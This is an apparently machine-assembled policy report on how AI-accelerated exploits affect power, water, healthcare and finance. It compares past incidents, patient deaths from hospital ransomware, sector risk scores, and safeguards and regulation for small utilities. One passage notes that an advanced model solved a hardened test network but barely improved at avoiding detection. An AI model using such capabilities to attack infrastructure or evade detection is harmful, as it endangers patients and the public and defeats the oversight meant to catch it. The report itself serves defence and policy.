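The Korean attackers took data and apparently left the banks running. WannaCry stopped services and, as far as anyone knows, took no data. The attack on Stryker destroyed data on the company's devices. Ransomware groups often disrupt services and also steal data, as at Change Healthcare, because a victim with good backups may still pay to keep stolen records private.

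Stopped services are a more urgent danger to a hospital than stolen data. A patient may die within a week if a blood test is late, while leaked records may lead to embarrassment or fraud over years. Automated attacks have so far resulted in data theft more often than in stopped services, probably because theft is easier. An intruder can copy records through one badly protected service, but encrypting a whole hospital's systems requires control of much of its network and usually more time inside it.

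Defenders cause some of the interruption themselves. The trusts that shut down uninfected computers during WannaCry, the New Mexico staff who unplugged theirs and the Indian operator that disconnected C-Edge all gave up service to contain an attack. Shutting down is sometimes the right choice. New Mexico began restoring its systems late the same afternoon, though the quick recovery may also mean that the intruders had not got far. If automated attacks raise the number of suspected intrusions, hospitals may lose more hours to precautionary shutdowns even if few attacks succeed.

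### Which attacks would a faster exploit have changed?

Few of the incidents above involved software flaws, so two further cases are useful here. In May 2023 a criminal group exploited a previously unknown flaw in a widely used file-transfer product and stole data from more than 2,700 organisations, including banks, insurers and hospitals. In November 2023 ransomware hit the New York brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC and disrupted its settlement of US government bonds. A security researcher said the firm's remote-access equipment appeared to lack a patch that had been available for about four weeks.

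| Main weakness | Incidents | Would a faster exploit have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaw without a patch installed | WannaCry; probably ICBC | Yes, it would have caught more organisations |
| Previously unknown flaw | File-transfer thefts 2023 | No, the attackers were already ahead of the patch |
| Stolen or misused access | Bangladesh Bank; Change Healthcare; Stryker; Binance; Arkéa | Little |
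| Exposed or badly configured systems | C-Edge; French blood service; Korean firms | Little, but automated searching finds such systems sooner |
| Unclear | Synnovis; five American hospitals in autumn 2026; Latin American and Indian firms | Unknown |

Attackers clearly or probably got in through a software flaw in only three of the eleven cases whose cause is reasonably clear. These are famous incidents, not a random sample, so the proportion means little by itself. Attackers may also have used flaws in the French controllers, and Arkéa's supplier may have failed to install a patch.

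Attacks that exploit software flaws can reach far more victims at once than attacks that use stolen passwords. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the thieves who exploited file-transfer software stole from thousands of organisations in a few days. A stolen password lets attackers into one company, and they can do damage on that scale only if the company is a hub like Change Healthcare. Faster exploits would therefore matter most in the rare attacks that hit a whole sector at once. AI agents could also help password attacks reach more victims by trying passwords and searching for mistakes at hundreds of firms in parallel. The security start-up described something close to this in Latin America.

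Time to exploit is a poor measure for some of the bank attacks, because nobody publishes a notice about a mistake in one bank's own web service. The bank has no patch to wait for and may not know about the mistake. Security then depends on whether the bank's testers or an attacker's AI finds it first. Birchall reports that in July 2026 the European Central Bank warned the heads of 110 banks that advanced models were making it "quicker and cheaper to identify and exploit vulnerabilities in IT systems".

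### Why more reports need not mean more attacks

Counts of attacks depend on who must report, what they must report and to whom. American healthcare organisations must tell the federal government within 60 days of discovering a breach of patient data that affects 500 or more people, and the government publishes a list of these breaches. Banks must tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours, but the regulator doesn't publish the notices. Publicly traded companies must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Stryker's losses became public this way, but a privately owned device maker could have kept its losses secret. Healthcare looks worse than finance in public records partly because its breaches are easier to see.

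Official figures for the same sector and year can also disagree. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre received 444 reports from healthcare organisations (238 of ransomware and 206 of data breaches), more than from any other critical sector. The federal list of healthcare breaches gained more than 700 entries that year. Reports to the FBI are voluntary, while the federal list also includes cases in which an employee looked at records without permission or emailed them to the wrong person. The list's yearly total had been above 700 since 2021, but the number of people affected rose steeply in 2024, mainly because of Change Healthcare. Incident counts can therefore look stable even when one attack exposes the data of half a country.

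These delays make autumn 2026 especially hard to judge. A hospital that discovered a breach in late November has until late January to report it, so any total for 2026 is still incomplete. The WannaCry figures were never complete. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports that neither the health department nor NHS England knew how many family doctors' appointments were cancelled or how many patients the five hospitals turned away.

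Closer checks also uncover more cases. South Korea's count of affected firms more than doubled within days, while the regulator reviewed 555 firms and found security deficiencies at 130. Some of the additional victims may have been attacked earlier and discovered it only when somebody checked. A country that ran no such review might report fewer AI-assisted attacks on its banks than South Korea did, even if it had suffered more.

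## In which sector would faster exploit development do the most harm?

Faster exploit development would probably do the most harm in healthcare. Hospitals run on ordinary office software, which they generally patch more slowly than banks do, and patients are at risk when the computers stop. But water systems are easier to attack, a successful attack on the power grid could do more damage, and banks would lose more of the protection they now get from patching.

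### What happens to patients when a hospital's computers stop

The best evidence comes from the United States. In an early version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared each attacked hospital with others in the same state but outside its local area, because nearby hospitals might have taken in its patients. No hospital characteristic they could observe predicted when an attack would come, so they treated the timing as close to random.

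In the first week of an attack, patient numbers fell by 17–25%, depending on the department, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. Numbers returned to normal within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, the death rate rose by 0.77 percentage points, or about a fifth, which is roughly 8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The rise was 1.2 points, or 36%, when the comparison group was instead hospitals attacked later.

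In their published study, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) estimated the increase at 34–38%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). They estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients, about one a month, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies.

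The smaller estimate in the early version fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some attacks may have hastened deaths by only days or weeks, or the sample may have been too small to show a lasting effect. But the count of deaths covers only patients in traditional Medicare, so the full number is probably higher.

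An attack on one hospital also affects others nearby. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Visits rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during it, and patients waited longer. Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests at hospitals near an attacked one, in which the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Few people have a cardiac arrest near any one hospital, so the exact size of that fall is uncertain.

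McGlave and colleagues found no overall rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The findings are compatible, because a crowded emergency department can treat most patients safely and still be too slow for someone whose heart has stopped. Distance makes delays worse, and Straw and colleagues report that the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times further from rural hospitals under attack than from urban ones.

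The WannaCry attack on England's health service had a milder measured effect. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, while activity across all trusts did not change significantly. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found higher mortality in 2017 at the trusts that WannaCry affected. A week of disruption is unlikely to explain higher mortality over the whole year, and those trusts may already have had other problems.

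### What a long blackout would do

No cyberattack has yet caused a blackout lasting days, so estimates of the damage come from models. *Business Blackout* (2015), which the insurance market Lloyd's produced with the University of Cambridge, estimates that an attack leaving 93 million Americans without power would cost $243 billion, or about $2,600 for each person affected. According to Fortune (2015), the attackers in this scenario disable 50 of the north-east's nearly 700 generators for about four days. Disabling twice as many would more than quadruple the cost, to over $1 trillion.

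A real blackout provides a partial check. On 28 April 2025 a technical fault cut power to 60 million people across most of Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, according to PISM's *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates 167 more deaths than expected in Spain over the next two days (range 28 to 300) and no clear increase in Portugal. CaixaBank Research found that Spanish households spent 34% less that day but more than usual afterwards, so models that count every lost sale as a loss will overstate the cost of a short blackout. A four-day blackout would do more harm per day, because generator fuel, refrigerated food and medicines would start to run out.

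Electricity matters so much partly because the other three sectors need it. Lloyd's expected water supplies to fail along with the electric pumps. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, and patients who depend on medical equipment at home may have no backup. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, cash machines, phones and internet access failed, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do – and do not – know about the blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025).

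Finance's central payment systems held up better. They kept running on backup arrangements, according to *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), but retail payments fell sharply because shops and other businesses had no backup of their own. González Constán, in *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, an article from Spain's central bank, advises people to keep some cash at home.

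Electricity depends much less on the other sectors than they depend on it. A power company can keep generating for days if its bank stops making payments, but it has less time if it loses cooling water or the communications it uses to control the grid.

How long utilities can run by hand is poorly documented. Two months after the 2015 attack in Ukraine, companies were still operating some substations manually, which suggests that staff can keep this up for a long time. The American water cases lasted only hours, so they are weaker evidence of how long staff can cope. Staffing is often the limit, since a utility with four operators and 20 unstaffed pumping stations cannot keep someone at each station around the clock. Manual control also helps only when the computers have failed but the power is still on.

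### How trouble at one bank could spread

Banks send one another large sums every day and rely on incoming payments to make their own. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) uses records of these payments to model an attack on one of the five most active American banks. For a day, the attacked bank can receive payments but not send them, so it absorbs other banks' money. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves end the day well below their usual level. On average, the attack impairs 31% of the network.

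In an earlier draft, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020, revised 2021), this figure was 38%, and the draft describes in more detail how the damage spreads. Only 6% of institutions were impaired, but they included some very large ones. When several banks lost service because they shared a supplier, an average of 60% of banks by assets were impaired. The total shortfall grew from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth.

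On 9% of days, the researchers could also find a group of small banks, each with under $10 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair at least one of the largest institutions. An attacker who picked the worst day for a particular large bank would do 38% more damage than one who picked at random. Choosing that day requires knowledge of payment patterns that outsiders rarely have, though an AI agent reading a bank's internal documents might find some of it.

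An impaired bank in this model is short of cash, not necessarily bankrupt. Central banks can lend to it, and most delayed payments can go through later. The main danger is that banks could lose confidence in one another and hold on to their money. Attacks so far have cost finance far less than the model's shortfalls. The World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024) reports that financial firms had lost $12 billion directly in two decades. The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance was more than half that sum, although Binance is an exchange rather than a bank.

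### The four sectors compared

The table scores each sector from 1 (well placed) to 3 (badly placed). The scores are judgements based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| | Electricity | Water | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchability | 2: deadlines for the main grid, but many industrial flaws have no patch | 3: few staff, no federal deadline | 3: hospitals must wait for device makers | 1: faster than most sectors |
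| Asset inventory | 2: detailed for important systems, a list of sites for the rest | 3: no duty to list devices | 3: thousands of devices that move between wards | 2: EU firms must register suppliers, but early records had many errors |
| Protocol security | 3: few operators turn on authentication | 3: few operators turn on authentication | 2: weak authentication, but staff can often catch errors | 1: authentication is standard |
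| Incident record | 2: blackouts in Ukraine, none in the US | 3: attackers targeted over 100 US systems in a month | 3: repeated loss of service | 2: large thefts, but most services kept running |
| Severity | 3: can affect whole regions and the other sectors | 1: usually one community | 2: deaths, mostly in one area | 2: could spread through payments |
| Fall-back | 2: manual switching, if there are enough staff | 2: manual pumping and stored water | 3: paper records and ambulance diversion, with more deaths | 1: other banks, cash and central-bank loans |
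| AI effect that matters most | Skill | Scale | Speed | Speed |

The last row follows from what has protected each sector so far. The grid has relied on equipment unfamiliar to attackers, small waterworks on going unnoticed, and banks and hospital IT departments on prompt patching.

International Monetary Fund staff put more weight on scale for finance. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that the main danger is attackers exploiting one flaw in shared technology at many institutions at once. Scale also depends on speed, because attackers can hit many banks through the same flaw only if they act before the banks patch it.

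### The easiest target, the worst attack and the largest change

Water systems are the easiest for an ordinary attacker to disrupt. Many of their controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them, so the attacker may need neither an exploit nor a password. A criminal who wants money has less reason to attack them, since a village waterworks can pay little ransom. Hospitals are harder to break into but can pay much more to get their systems back.

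A single successful attack would do the most harm in electricity. Spain's ten-hour blackout may have led to more than twice as many deaths as all 74 American ransomware attacks in the Medicare estimate, though the two figures cover different populations and both are uncertain. But attackers would find it very hard to cause a blackout on that scale. In the Lloyd's scenario, they have to disable 50 generators at about the same time, and may need to understand each one.

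In percentage terms, AI increases risk most in finance. Suppose AI cuts the time to exploit from 30 days to one. In Tenable's data, banks and insurers took an average of 45 days to fix one firewall flaw. At that pace, the formula used earlier for patching implies that a bank's exposure to working attacks would rise by 90%. Healthcare took 71 days to fix a different flaw, which implies a rise of 50%. For a waterworks that takes a year to patch, the rise would be only 8%.

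The order reverses if the increase is measured in days. The bank gains 21 days of exposure, the hospital 23 and the waterworks 28. These numbers are close, so the harm depends mostly on what attackers can do with each extra day. At the waterworks they may not need an exploit, so the extra days change little. Healthcare comes first mainly because deaths are irreversible, whereas a bank can usually repay its customers and restore its records.

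AI could also disrupt banks without any attack. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that AI was likely to uncover many more flaws. Firms that rush to fix them could cause outages. Hospitals and power companies face the same problem, often with fewer people to test the changes.

### Does the ranking survive different weights?

The first four rows of the table describe exposure, and the severity and fall-back rows describe consequence. The next table estimates expected harm as the average exposure score multiplied by the average consequence score. It also shows the results under different assumptions.

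| Method | Electricity | Water | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Exposure × consequence | 5.6 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| The same, without the incident record | 5.8 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| The same as the second row, with electricity's severity raised to 10 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Water ranks first on exposure alone, but healthcare ranks first when consequences are included. Leaving out the incident record, the least reliable criterion, doesn't change that order. Finance stays last even if its severity score is raised to 3.

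The ranking depends most on how bad a grid attack could be. A scale of 1 to 3 can't show that one disaster might be hundreds of times worse than another. Electricity would rank above healthcare if its severity score were above about 4.

Comparing deaths is rougher but more concrete. The Medicare estimate implies about 12 deaths a year from ransomware in American hospitals. Cyberattacks would have to cause a blackout as deadly as Spain's about once every 14 years to match that, or more often if the Medicare figure is too low, as it probably is. Electricity ranks first for anyone who expects such attacks every few years.

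Even then, electricity would rank first mainly because of AI's effect on attackers' skill. An attacker who wants to shut down generators has to understand the equipment, so developing an exploit for office software faster gives them only part of what they need. A hospital's office software holds the records, test results and prescriptions that doctors need, so disabling it is enough to disrupt care.

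### Large and small operators

The electricity scores combine the severity of an attack on large operators with some of the weaknesses of small ones. The companies that run the main grid must keep detailed records and meet patching deadlines. A small municipal utility may do neither, but an attack on it could black out only its own town. Scored separately, large operators get 5.0 and small ones 4.1, both below the sector's 5.6. Water has a similar split between large and small systems, although some large systems are also exposed.

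The case that healthcare would suffer the most harm is stronger when large and small hospitals are considered separately, because neither group is clearly safe. Criminals seem to prefer larger hospitals. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that attacked hospitals had average operating revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for the others, though attacks on large hospitals may be more likely to become known, which would exaggerate the difference. Small rural hospitals have fewer known attacks, but their patients have to travel further for care elsewhere.

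In finance, size is a poor guide to protection, because the suppliers that patch small banks' rented software carry much of the risk.

An organisation's size therefore predicts some kinds of exposure better than its sector does, such as whether anyone is watching the network at night. In Littleton, Massachusetts, for example, one small utility has to protect both the electricity and the water supply. But large organisations have more equipment to lose track of, and Moody's found that those with large networks tended to have more old unpatched flaws. Sector better predicts whether machines check who is giving an order, and what happens when the machines fail.

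Adrian and colleagues also note that financial firms in poorer countries often buy custom software from small suppliers, which can delay patches. No study has measured large and small operators in all four sectors in the same way, so nobody can yet say how much of the difference comes from size.

### Is AI the problem, or exposed equipment?

In August 2026, American agencies described AI-written exploits for industrial controllers as an evolution in attackers' capabilities. Many practitioners blame equipment that operators left exposed or unpatched. According to *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026), they think AI has not fundamentally changed how attackers break in.

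The experts Sabin interviewed also accept that AI reduces the time and expertise an attack requires. Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks said that attackers once had to get hold of a device or study its manuals before they could attack it. The two sides disagree mainly about how much this reduction matters while so many controllers remain open to anyone.

The record so far supports the practitioners' view. The FBI and CISA reported that attackers in the spring 2026 campaign disrupted some victims through internet-reachable controllers, and no one has documented any use of AI in the July attacks. The AI-assisted activity that the agencies described in August was mostly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destruction, according to *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI.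 Taking controllers off the internet would have stopped many of these attacks, whether or not the attackers used AI.

The agencies have the better argument about where things are heading. In a joint statement, the FCA (a British regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury say that leading models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and work faster and more cheaply. But Bailey said in July that even the best models struggled to work reliably and covertly in demanding real conditions. GPT-6 Astra has since solved AISI's hardened test network but barely improved at avoiding detection, so his doubt about covertness still stands.

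Decoy controllers could help settle the dispute, because researchers can keep their exposure constant while attackers' tools change. If attacks on the decoys rise, the cause can't be greater exposure, but it could be political tension, as in the case of Iran. To separate that from the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare attacks on common and obscure controller models. A conflict should increase attacks on both, but AI should help attackers most with the equipment they know least about.

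Investigators could also look for physical damage at sites that had changed their passwords and closed their outside connections, or damage by groups with no previous experience of industrial equipment. Either would support the agencies' view. If experienced groups cause nearly all the damage in the next few years, and do so at exposed sites, the practitioners will have been right.

Faster exploit development should matter most to banks and hospitals. If it is having much effect there, organisations that patch within two weeks will start to suffer more break-ins through newly disclosed flaws. If they don't, it has not yet changed much in either sector.

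## Which safeguards are realistic for power and water utilities?

Power and water utilities could have blocked most of the attacks described earlier without faster patching. The attackers mostly used weak passwords or controllers that owners had left open to the internet, and the measures against both are old and fairly cheap. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (May 2025) recommended them more than a year before the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. But it is hard to find someone to do the work at a utility where one person both tests the water and looks after the computers.

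### What each safeguard would have stopped

The table compares seven safeguards with the known incidents. The costs are rough judgements, because little public price data exists for small utilities.

| Safeguard | Attacks it would probably have stopped or limited | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers off the public internet | Aliquippa 2023; Iran-linked campaign and July attacks, 2026 | Staff time and more site visits |
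| Controlled gateway with a second factor | Polish wind and solar farms; possibly Ukraine 2015 | Equipment, set-up and constant patching |
| Unique passwords | Aliquippa; smaller Polish heating plant; some damage at the Polish farms | Staff time |
| Physical switch against remote changes | Rewritten programs in the Iran-linked campaign | A site visit for every change |
| One-way data link | Intrusions through connections that only need to send readings out | Specialist design and equipment |
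| Checked backups | None, but they shortened outages in Braham and Poland | Staff time |
| Practised manual operation | None, but it shortened outages in Ukraine and Aliquippa | Training and enough people |

Two attacks that are not in the table require other measures. At Littleton, the intruders exploited an unpatched firewall, so prompt patching might have stopped them. Near Kyiv in 2016, the intruders were already inside the network when they sent commands to the breakers, and segmentation and monitoring might have stopped that attack.

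Unplugging a modem costs almost nothing, but the utility usually has a reason for using it. If four operators look after 20 unstaffed sites and each visit takes half an hour including the drive, visiting every site daily takes 10 hours, nearly a third of their combined working day. But many sites only need to send readings. A tank can report its water level to the office while a controller on site starts and stops the pump, so nobody outside needs to send the controller commands.

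Where staff do need remote control, the FBI and EPA recommend sending all of it through a monitored gateway. A password alone opened the gateway at the Polish farms. Requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key, would have made a stolen password much less useful there.

Gateways are also ordinary IT, which advanced models attack well, so a utility that puts its controllers behind one becomes more exposed to attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster. The gateway is still worth installing, because the utility then has one device to patch quickly instead of 20 that it may not be able to patch at all. A utility without IT staff could pay a supplier to install the gateway's updates within days.

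Passwords on the devices themselves are a second barrier, and they protected some computers at the Polish farms. But some old controllers have weak password protection or none, and Iran-linked attackers bypassed password protection on one maker's equipment. Even a controller with a password isn't safe to leave open to the internet.

Many controllers also have a physical switch that blocks changes to their program. The FBI and EPA advise operators to allow changes only during updates. The switch costs nothing to use, but a contractor must then visit the site for each change. Staff must also check the program before they turn the switch, or they may lock in an attacker's alterations. The switch usually doesn't block everyday commands, such as a new target level for a tank, so an intruder on the network could still misuse a pump.

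A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that carries readings out of a plant and nothing back in. It suits a power station or a large treatment plant with operators on site, but not a pumping station run remotely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that a badly deployed link can disrupt operations, for example by dropping the replies machines exchange when they connect, and tells operators to get expert help.

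Backups can shorten an outage. In Braham, Minnesota, staff isolated the damaged system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026). The town's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so staff had time to spare. A backup can also contain the attacker's changes, particularly where the equipment seemed to work normally, as it did at one site in the Iran-linked campaign. The FBI and EPA therefore tell operators to compare the program with a known good version before restoring it. If the equipment is safe, staff should also save its logs before resetting it, because a reset can destroy them, as happened at the smaller Polish heating plant.

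Officials in Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them from the mobile network and ran the sites by hand until they had resolved the breach. Practicing manual operation can reveal a seized valve or a missing key before an attack does. Staff also need readings that don't pass through the controller, such as those from a mechanical pressure gauge, because the Iran-linked attackers falsified what operators saw on their screens.

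### What a town can do in a week, in a year and with outside money

In a week, a utility with a handful of staff can unplug every outside connection that nobody can justify, starting with those that contractors installed. It can replace factory passwords one site at a time, because control-room software that still uses an old password may stop working. Staff can save a copy of each controller's program on an offline drive and check the programs, though they may need the contractor's help if the contractor holds the only copy. They can also turn the switches and run each pump by hand, and print the phone numbers they would need without a network.

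Within a year, a utility can install a gateway that requires a second authentication factor, separate its control network from its office network, and specify in its next contractor agreement how the contractor's engineers may connect. The FBI and EPA also recommend listing equipment that will lose manufacturer support in the next 12 months and reviewing the list every quarter. If a utility can't replace a device in time, it should isolate the device and set a firm date for retiring it.

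Most small utilities would need outside money to replace old controllers and rewrite the programs that run on them. They would also need it for round-the-clock monitoring, which takes at least five full-time people. A shared service could monitor utilities in many towns for the price of one such team.

A small electricity distributor can follow much the same plan, but it needs trained crews for manual operation. Opening and closing breakers at a substation is dangerous, so the company can't rely on whoever is on duty.

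### Private mobile networks and shared contractors

The FBI and EPA suggest private mobile networks, but these need the isolation between devices that was missing in Poland. A utility that buys this service should ask the phone company to block devices from connecting to each other, then have someone test the block from a modem at another site.

The Australian guidance advises operators to treat all phone company links as untrusted and potentially hostile. It recommends separate encryption equipment instead of the encryption built into industrial devices. A town could install a small encrypting router at each site, which is far cheaper than a new controller but adds another device to patch.

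Integrators who repeat the same weak set-up in many towns are a harder problem, but they could also correct it everywhere, so pressure on a few companies might protect more places than advice to each town. American federal law places no general cybersecurity duty on integrators, and a single small customer has little bargaining power. Towns could negotiate better by agreeing on standard contract terms through a state association.

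According to ASIS International, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wants manufacturers and system designers to deliver equipment with secure settings and safe remote access from the start. That would help new installations, but controllers already in pumping stations may stay there for another decade.

### Running without the internet or outside support

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to keep essential services running during a conflict. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it told operators to assume that phone, internet and supplier connections would be unreliable and that attackers would already have some access to their control networks. Operators should be able to isolate their vital systems and keep them running "for weeks to months".

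The detailed guide to isolation appeared on 28 July, while Minnesota towns were losing control of their water equipment. The Australian agency developed it with international partners, including CISA. Under the guide, an operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service, then works out which other essential services depend on that service and how much of it they need. The operator also maps every connection to those systems and builds in points where staff can cut each one.

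The guide illustrates the plan with a fictional electricity transmission company, which disconnects in five stages:

1. Remote workers lose access to the control systems.
2. Staff on the company's own premises lose remote access too.
3. The company cuts all links between its control systems and other networks, such as the office.
4. It cuts the less important links to other control systems.
5. It isolates its control systems completely.

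The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. It should also test the isolation of all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss dependencies, such as a control room that relies on the office network to log staff in or keep its clocks correct.

Isolation has its own risks. Patching falls behind, outside monitoring stops, and staff have to carry files in on portable drives that may be infected. Many operators may also need the same fuel, chemicals and contractors during a crisis.

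Isolation may be easier for small waterworks than for large power companies, because the waterworks exchange little data with anyone, while grid operators must keep supply and demand in balance with their neighbours. However, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that a power company with reduced capacity can choose to supply one customer before another, but water systems aren't designed to do that. WaterISAC recommends that utilities keep a printed copy of the plan in case they lose access to the computers that store it.

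CI Fortify is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to become a baseline that is hard to ignore after an incident (*CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). CISA has started pilot assessments of operators' ability to run in isolation. Its regional offices are central to that work but have lost many staff, so the approval CISA received to hire 329 people matters as much as its advice.

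### The FBI's Countershift campaign

On 30 November 2026 the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign on defending against automated attacks. Utilities can join the campaign, which runs until 1 March across all 55 FBI field offices with help from CISA and the National Security Agency (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). The FBI describes six changes in how attackers work and recommends one action for each.

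Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said attackers using one AI tool had in some cases gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Otto (2026) notes in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the FBI did not say how common this was.

The most useful of the recommended actions for utilities is to decide beforehand which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service. A small waterworks has nobody watching its network overnight, so a fast intruder would finish before anyone read an alarm. Its remote connections can be cut off automatically if each controller can run its pump safely alone. A grid control centre that did the same could be unable to monitor much of its network, so a person should probably make that decision.

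Other actions cover the passwords and keys stored in software, and checks on updates before installation. These matter more to a large power company than to a small-town utility with a few computers. The campaign also aims to get victims to contact the FBI earlier, since many organisations call only after the attack is over (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). The campaign is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

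### Who can require these measures?

Regulators can require most of the seven safeguards at the largest American power companies and almost none at American water utilities.

| Rules | Who must comply | What they require | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's main standards | Owners of high- and medium-impact grid systems | Controlled remote access with a second factor, password rules, recovery plans | In force |
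| NERC's rules for low-impact sites | Owners of smaller plants and substations on the main grid | Limits on vendors' remote access; later, checks on remote users and detection of malicious traffic | Vendor limits in force since April; the rest due in about three years |
| NERC's internal monitoring standard | Owners of high-impact and many medium-impact systems | Watching traffic inside the control network | Deadlines in 2028 and 2030 |
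| US water law | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment and an emergency plan | In force, with no list of safeguards |
| UK energy rules | The most critical operators | Security measures in proportion to the risk | Under review |
| The EU's NIS2 directive | Most medium and large energy and water companies | Risk management, backups, supplier checks and a second factor where appropriate | National laws were due in October 2024, and many countries were late |

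NERC's main standards require a second authentication factor for remote users, which the Polish wind and solar farms lacked. But that requirement doesn't apply to most comparable American farms, which are either rated low impact or too small for the standards to cover. The new checks on remote users will narrow that gap only around 2029. Internal monitoring gives staff a chance to notice intruders who are already past the gateway, as the attackers in the Ukrainian case were for about six months.

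NIS2 covers smaller operators than NERC's standards, and it applies to drinking water and wastewater as well as energy. Companies must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and the most important ones face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But companies with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover are usually exempt, so a village waterworks in Europe may have no more obligations than one in the United States.

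Britain plans to extend its rules gradually. By the end of 2027, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and its partners will review the size thresholds that decide which energy companies the rules cover. By the end of 2030, they intend to designate critical suppliers and set targets for them, which could bring some integrators under direct supervision. Some of this depends on the bill that was before Parliament in May. The department says earlier ministerial deadlines significantly improved the sector's resilience, though this is the government's assessment of its own policy. It also acknowledges a shortage of people who understand both engineering and cybersecurity, and new rules will increase demand for them.

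EPA withdrew its 2023 order to check cybersecurity during routine water inspections after states sued over its lack of explicit authority, according to Water Online (2026). Federal rules require most community water systems to be inspected every three years. If the order had stayed in force, states would have checked most of them at least once before July 2026. Inspectors might have missed hidden modems, and towns might not have fixed the problems inspectors found, but some of the open controllers would probably have been off the internet by then.

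### The bills and money proposed since July 2026

On 7 August two Democratic senators, Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill to give EPA that authority, and the Senate referred it to committee (U.S. Congress, *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, 2026). EPA could order utilities to fix the weaknesses it finds and require cybersecurity evaluations of large ones (Willson, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, 2026). The standards would be tiered, with more flexibility for small systems. A spokesperson for Schiff said the senator might try to attach the bill to a larger package before the end of the year. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends.

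The bill would authorise an extra $300 million a year, according to Wastewater Digest's *Water Cyber Shield Act targets cybersecurity gaps in water sector*. Split evenly among about 49,500 community water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, the money would come to roughly $4,500 each. That might pay for a gateway, but not for new controllers. Congress would also have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

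Republicans and industry groups have long resisted mandatory standards for water. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee handling the bill, argues that utilities need more resources. She told Willson that "they don't know what to ask for" because they had never faced such a challenge. *Summary Water Cyber Shield Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, also acknowledges that water systems need more resources and that ratepayers are already bearing costs.

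Utilities have long had voluntary advice, and July showed how many had not followed it. But a mandate without funding would force a town with 300 customers to either pay a fine or raise water bills. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, 2026), by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, sensibly proposes stronger defences at large utilities, hands-on help for small ones, and federal support for both. Since large systems serve most of the population, a mandate limited to them would protect most households without imposing requirements on the smallest towns.

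Other proposals would spend money without giving EPA new powers. Easterly has called for at least $3 billion over several years for state and local cybersecurity grants, including some for ageing water controls. A House bill would give operators of critical infrastructure free access to advanced AI models through a $100 million pilot (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). The pilot would do little for a town with nobody to act on the models' findings. Illinois lawmakers were drafting their own cybersecurity rules for water utilities in September (Shea, 2026, *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities*).

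### Volunteers and shared services

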